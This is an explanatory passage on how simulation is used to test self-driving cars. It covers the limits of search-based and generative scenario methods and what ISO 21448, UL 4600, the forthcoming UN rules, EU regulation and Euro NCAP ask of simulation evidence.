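Search algorithms can find failures that nobody anticipated, as long as those failures are combinations of things the simulator already varies. Norden and colleagues found a crash in direct sunlight when they tested openpilot, and no engineer had to specify it in advance. But a search can't discover that a car drives into floodwater if the simulator has no water on the road. A search can also miss combinations that the simulator is able to produce, as the importance-sampling examples showed.

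Generative models such as the Waymo World Model can simulate a wider range of conditions, including flooded streets, but an engineer usually still has to think of a condition and request it. Engineers can instead generate scenes at random, but the frequency of each condition then reflects the model's training data rather than the roads where the fleet will drive. Either way, they have to estimate separately how often the fleet will encounter a new condition before they can include it in a crash rate.

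One expert told Song and colleagues that scenarios generated by optimisation or AI can be unrepresentative of actual driving. Li and colleagues warn of "false rejection", in which a car fails a test that no car with its braking and acceleration could pass. They also describe the opposite mistake, "false acceptance", in which a test is so easy that a reckless car passes. For example, a car that reaches a green light at constant speed gives no evidence that it would have stopped for a red one.

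Li and colleagues recommend that even the hardest tests leave the car a feasible way to avoid a crash. This is fair when judging the driving software, but an estimated crash rate must also include unavoidable crashes, as often as they happen on real roads.

There is therefore a strong case for using search and generation to add to the list of known failures. If a generated scene causes a failure, engineers can look for similar scenes in their fleet's recordings and count them. This helps them estimate how often cars encounter some conditions, but it works poorly for conditions so rare that the recordings contain no examples.

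### What standards and regulators ask of simulation

ISO 21448, the international standard on "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), covers conditions that developers have not listed. It divides driving scenarios by whether developers know about them and whether they are hazardous. Developers evaluate the known hazardous scenarios, look for unknown ones through broader testing, and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. They can use simulation for this, but they have to justify that it is suitable.

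UL 4600, a US standard first published in 2020, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a vehicle is acceptably safe. A developer that relies on simulation has to argue that the simulation results are valid. The standard doesn't set a required number of miles or a maximum crash rate.

New United Nations rules on automated driving are close to taking effect. UN News (2026) reported in June that the rules require a car to drive at least as well as a competent human, and that manufacturers must provide evidence from simulation, track tests and real-world trials. Regulators adopted identical rules under two separate international agreements, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

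The rules were not yet in force in early December 2026. Under one agreement, countries have six months from 30 July, the date of the United Nations (2026) notice, to object to draft Regulation No. 185. It becomes law at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object. Under the other agreement, the rules take the form of a Global Technical Regulation. NHTSA (2026) asked for public comments on a draft of this version, partly to consider how it might relate to future US rules.

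These rules contain few fixed tests. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a page on a site that tracks vehicle regulations, reports that they rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and monitoring after launch than on strict pass marks. Monitoring is the most likely of these to reveal unlisted conditions, but only after cars have encountered them on public roads.

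The requirements for simulation mostly concern its accuracy. According to the simulation company rFpro (*Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*), the draft Global Technical Regulation requires manufacturers to state the limits and uncertainties of their simulation tools, estimate numerical errors and explain any differences from real results. A June proposal listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) would also require them to document the scope and limitations of each set of tools.

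According to explanatory text published by GlobalAutoRegs, assessors can ask for variations on a manufacturer's tests, including conditions at or beyond the limits of what the car is designed for, but their requests should be compatible with what the simulation tools can do. If a simulator can't reproduce fog in lidar data, assessors would need evidence from a track or a road instead. Regulators were still revising their guidance on the rules in September.

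The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), last consolidated in March 2026, sets the European Union's approval rules for fully automated vehicles and includes criteria for judging whether simulation results are credible.

Consumer safety ratings can demand much less of simulated perception. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, allows simulation models to assume perfect perception in its *Supporting Protocol Safe Driving Crash Avoidance Virtual Testing*. A car that often misses pedestrians in low sun could therefore do well in the simulated tests.
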